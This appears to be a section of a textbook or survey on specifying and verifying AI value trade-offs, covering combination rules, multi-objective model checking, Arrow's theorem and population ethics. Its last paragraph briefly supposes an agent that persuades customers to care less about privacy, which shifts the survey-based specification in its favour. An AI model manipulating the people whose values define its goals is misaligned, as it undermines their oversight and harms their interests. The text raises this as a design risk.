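Suppose a customer-service agent can deal with a complaint in three ways. The designers score each one from 0 to 10 for how much it benefits the customer and how well it protects the customer's privacy:

| Action | Benefit | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A: send the customer's whole file to a partner company | 10 | 0 |
| B: send nothing and leave the problem unsolved | 0 | 10 |
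| C: send a summary, which partly solves the problem | 4 | 4 |

There are four common ways to combine such scores:

- A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and selects the highest total.
- A *lexicographic order*, like the one in the aircraft's ethical policy, uses a less important value only to break a tie.
- *Minimum thresholds* accept every action that scores high enough on each value.
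- A *partial order* ranks one action above another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. It then *dominates* the other action. An action passes if no available action dominates it.

Now suppose the agent always sends the whole file, and someone asks a verifier to prove that "the agent chose the best action".

| Rule | Actions that pass | Result for an agent that chooses A |
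|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, more weight on benefit | A | Proved |
| Weighted sum, more weight on privacy | B | Refuted |
| Benefit first | A | Proved |
| Privacy first | B | Refuted |
| At least 3 on each value | C | Refuted |
| Partial order | A, B and C | Proved |

The verifier makes no mistake in any row, and the agent behaves identically in all of them.

### What each rule can express

A weighted sum can express an exchange rate, such as two points of privacy for one point of benefit, and the verifier has only one number per action to compare. But no choice of weights makes C the top-scoring action, although no other action dominates it. If benefit has weight w and privacy has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C, so A or B always totals at least 5. A designer who kept adjusting the weights would see the agent switch between A and B without ever compromising,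 even if most customers would prefer the summary. Taking the square root of each score first would help here, because with equal weights of 1, A and B would total about 3.2 and C would total 4. But the designer would have to justify the square roots as well as the weights.

A lexicographic order ranks values so that no amount of a lower one makes up for any loss of a higher one. The verifier's task is the same as it was for the aircraft. The drawback is that a tiny difference in the higher value can decide the choice. If benefit comes first, an action that scores 5 for benefit and 0 for privacy beats one that scores 4.9 for benefit and 10 for privacy. Weights can imitate this order, as Nayebi's did for the shutdown agent, but only if there is a smallest possible difference in benefit. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 11 for benefit and 1 for privacy always put benefit first,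 because one point of benefit outweighs ten points of privacy.

Thresholds suit values that people want enough of, rather than as much as possible. They are also the easiest rule to verify, because the verifier can check each value separately and doesn't need to know what else the agent could have done. Under the other three rules, as in Formal Raising, the verdict depends on which alternatives are listed. But thresholds may be impossible to meet together, as they would be here if both were 5. They also don't distinguish between actions that pass, so an action that scored 9 on both values would count as no better than C.

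Some frameworks use more than one rule to combine values. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) gives each norm a score that is negative when an agent violates the norm. An action is admissible if none of its scores is negative, and its "conscience score" is the weighted sum of them all. An inadmissible action can therefore have a higher conscience score than an admissible one. If the norms are the thresholds of 3 and each has a weight of 1, A scores 7 and −3, which sum to 4, while C scores 1 and 1, which sum to 2. A has the higher conscience score even though it violates a norm. The filter that corrects the agent's actions avoids this problem by counting only violations. But it also penalises large corrections, so if the penalty for violations is too small, the corrected action can still violate a norm.

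A partial order needs no weights or ranking, so people who disagree about those can still accept it. Its weakness is that it permits so many actions. If scores on ten values were independent, a given action would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating another on all ten. Checking decisions one at a time may also not be enough. Suppose the agent plans to do A, switches to B, and then switches to an action that scores 9 for benefit and 0 for privacy. In each switch, the old action doesn't dominate the new one, but the agent ends up with something strictly worse than A. To prevent this, the specification could forbid the agent from choosing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but the verifier would then have to check whole sequences of decisions. The rulebooks for self-driving cars leave fewer comparisons open because they add priorities to a partial order.

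### Which combinations any agent could achieve

Before setting thresholds, designers may want to know whether any agent could meet them all. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows how to check this. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses an action in each state, and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may include random choices. Given several properties and a minimum probability for each, the method determines whether a single strategy can meet every minimum.

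A combination of probabilities is *achievable* if some strategy does at least that well on every property. The *Pareto curve* consists of the achievable combinations that no other achievable combination dominates. In Etessami and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach two goals and has three actions. The first action reaches only the first goal, with probability 0.6; the second reaches only the second goal, with probability 0.8; and the third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. If the agent wants equal chances of reaching each goal, mixing the first two actions at random gives at most about 0.34 for each, so the third action is an improvement and lies on the curve.

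For goals that end the process when the agent reaches them, the method uses linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints:

1. Remove the states from which the agent can't reach any goal.
2. For each remaining state and action, create a variable for the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state.
3. Require the expected number of departures from each state to equal the expected number of arrivals, plus the probability of starting there.
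4. Require the expected number of arrivals at each goal, which equals the probability of reaching it, to be at least the chosen minimum.

If no numbers satisfy the constraints, no strategy can meet all the minimums. If some do, they define a strategy that meets them, in which the agent picks each action in a state with probability proportional to that action's variable. For more general temporal properties, Etessami and colleagues first convert the problem into one about reaching goals, and the agent's choices may then have to depend on what happened earlier.

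Testing one set of thresholds takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. For goals of this kind, each extra objective adds only one inequality. For properties in temporal logic, the worst-case bound is doubly exponential in the size of the query, but the same bound applies to a single property. Having several values therefore doesn't by itself make the test intractable.

Showing people all the trade-offs is harder. Even with two goals, the number of corners on the exact trade-off curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Etessami and colleagues can approximate the curve efficiently to any chosen accuracy, but their analysis focuses on large models with few properties. Testing ten thresholds for each of five values would require designers to check 100,000 combinations.

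The same reasoning works for average scores, but it changes the verdict on the summary. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the customer-service agent chooses A, B and C. Its average scores are 10a + 4c for benefit and 10b + 4c for privacy. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the two averages add up to 10 − 2c. This total is never more than 10, so no agent could meet a specification that requires an average of 6 on both values. Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 5 on both, which is better than the 4 on both from always choosing C.

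But the coin toss gives every customer 0 on one of the two values, whereas C gives everyone 4 on both. The coin toss passes if the thresholds of 3 apply to averages, but only C passes if they apply to each customer.

### The cost of agreeing on scores

People may also disagree about the scores. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much a group of people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, appeared in 2025.

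There are N participants and M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every situation in a finite set. The participants begin with different beliefs about which situation they are in, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of participants, the two expected scores very probably differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

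M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Going from 5 objectives and 10 participants to 50 objectives and 1,000 participants multiplies this by 100,000. The result assumes perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages. These generous assumptions strengthen it, because real participants would find agreement harder.

Nayebi also shows that such participants can always reach agreement. If each objective has at most D possible situations and the whole process may fail with probability δ, the number of messages is at most on the order of

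MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For participants with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound is astronomically large even with two participants and one objective, although agreement may take less time than the bound allows. A separate lower bound shows that participants who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling can need a number of samples exponential in D when very rare situations are involved.

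Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable" and recommends agreeing on a short list. A short list helps, but the general lower bound gives limited support to the claim of intractability. Doubling the number of objectives only doubles the bound, so, as Nayebi acknowledges, the bound grows exponentially only if the number of objectives or participants grows exponentially.

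The model also leaves out much of what people argue about, because it assumes that all participants score a situation with the same function and differ only in their beliefs about which situation they are in. It doesn't cover the people who disagreed about the polluting factory, since they could agree on all the facts and still disagree. Even a group that accepted all six scores in the table for A, B and C would still need a rule for combining them to choose an action.

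### Combining different people's rankings

Suppose three customers have to choose the agent's policy together, and each has a different way of combining the scores:

| Customer | Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Benefit first | A, C, B |
| Tom | At least 3 on each value, then privacy | C, B, A |
| Ivan | Weighted sum, 55% on privacy | B, A, C |

Ruth and Ivan prefer A to C, Ruth and Tom prefer C to B, and Tom and Ivan prefer B to A. Majority voting therefore ranks A above C, C above B and B above A, so none of the three actions is best.

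Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Take at least three options and a finite group of at least two people. Suppose a method turns every possible set of individual rankings, with ties allowed, into a group ranking that compares all the options and contains no cycles. Arrow's theorem states that the method can't meet all three of these conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
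- *Independence*: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- *No dictator*: there is no person whose preference for any x over any y always decides the group ranking, whatever the others think.

A points system is a reasonable method, but it violates one of these conditions, independence. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A, B and C tie with three points each. If Ruth then moves C to last place, B goes up to four points and A stays at three. The group now prefers B to A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A verifier could prove that a program counts the points correctly, but no program can meet all of Arrow's conditions, just as no verifier could certify all three fairness equalities for COMPAS.

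One reply is that people's rankings are usually less varied than the theorem allows. Suppose an odd number of people agree on how to order the options along a line, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Majority voting then never produces a cycle. If the line runs from benefit to privacy, with C in the middle, Ivan breaks this pattern because he ranks C last. If he ranked the actions B, C, A instead, C would beat both alternatives. A company could check whether its customers' rankings fit the pattern, but it couldn't guarantee that next year's would.

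Another reply is to use more information than rankings. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it assumes that different people's preferences are incomparable. If Ruth's preference for A were known to be twice as strong as Tom's preference for B, a system could add up such strengths. This avoids the theorem, but someone then has to decide how to compare Ruth's strength of feeling with Tom's. (Eckersley also mentions a need to give people incentives to vote honestly, but that belongs to a later theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite.)

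A group can also drop the requirement to rank every option. It could rank one option above another only when everyone agrees, which leaves A, B and C unranked here.

### Conflicts within one set of values

Eckersley is more concerned with conflicts that would remain even if everyone had the same values. These conflicts come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. An AI system that helps allocate medical resources could affect such outcomes. Eckersley describes a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that four plausible conditions contradict each other. The numbers below are only an illustration.

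1. Start with 1,000 people who all have a very high welfare of 100. The first condition is that some population of this kind is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare. Suppose this is one.
2. Raise those people to 101 and add a million people with a welfare of 1. By the second condition, improving existing lives and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
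3. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. Both the total and the average rise, and inequality disappears. By the third condition, this is at least as good, provided that enough people were added in the second step.
4. Raise everyone to 3. By the fourth condition, this is better, because it is an equal population of the same size in which everyone is better off.

The final population is therefore better than the original one. But everyone in the final population has very low welfare, so the first condition implies that the original population is at least as good. These two results contradict each other, so no complete ranking of outcomes can meet all four conditions.

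Learning a ranking from human feedback doesn't avoid this problem. A network that gives every outcome a single number can't produce a ranking with a cycle, so it must violate at least one condition. Eckersley points out that human supervisors may also accept each step when they see it separately.

Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons uncertain, for example by using a partial order, and proves that at least two comparisons in such a cycle must be uncertain. If only the comparison between the first and last populations were uncertain, the other comparisons would settle it by implying that the last was better. In an uncertain case, the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal. A verifier could prove that the system always asks a person in such cases, but the person would then face the same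 conflict.

The theorem has limited relevance to the systems verified so far. Refusing a loan or calling an ambulance rarely raises the question of how many people should exist, and the four conditions don't contradict each other when the same people exist in every outcome. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between values such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and suggests that mathematicians have proved more theorems about welfare because they have studied it for longer. The fairness results show that such conflicts do arise for fairness, but for the other values this remains a conjecture.

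Another response is to accept a conclusion that seems wrong. Some philosophers, for example, accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a high-stakes system while people still disagree about it.

### When values change

The four combination rules all start with a separate score for each value, but values may not be independent. Tzeng and Dignum draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which values form a system and can support or oppose one another. Their example is content moderation, where freedom of expression may conflict with protecting one user from harm but support respect for another. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent this, because an extra point on one value always adds the same amount to the total. Designers could make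 the weights depend on the situation, but then the system must recognise the situation correctly.

Values also change over time. Tzeng and Dignum argue that as people become more concerned about the environment, AI systems may have to prioritize sustainability over other values. They also describe short-term compromises, as when an employee who values transparency withholds information from a client during a negotiation because a manager asks. A specification requiring transparency at every moment would forbid this, while one requiring it only eventually could permit a very long delay.

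*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and finds that context and changing values are recurring topics. It defines value alignment as an ongoing process rather than something developers finish once. The review shows that researchers take changing values seriously, but it doesn't measure how quickly they change.

A change in values doesn't make an old proof incorrect, because the proof still shows that the agent met the old specification. Whether it also covers the new one depends on the change and the combination rule:

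| Rule | Changes that the old proof survives | Changes that need a new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Small changes in weights, if the same action stays best | Larger changes, or a new value |
| Lexicographic order | A new value at the bottom, unless the best actions were tied | A new value higher up, or a different order |
| Thresholds | Lower thresholds | Higher thresholds, or a new value (for that value only) |
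| Partial order | A new value, unless the chosen action tied with another on all the old ones | Removing a value |

Engineers can prepare for some of these changes by proving that A is at least as good as the alternatives for every benefit weight from 0.5 to 1, rather than proving only that it is best at 0.6. They then know how far customers' priorities can move before the proof stops applying. If the specification is in a separate monitor, they can also replace the specification without retraining the agent. A network trained to satisfy the old specification may need retraining and a new proof.

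McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous agents' actions can also shape how human values develop. Suppose a specification takes its weights from a regular survey of customers, and an agent that always chooses A persuades them to care less about privacy. Choosing A could then violate the specification one year and comply with it the next. Using only the values customers held before they met the agent would prevent this, but it would also leave out changes in their values that the agent didn't cause.
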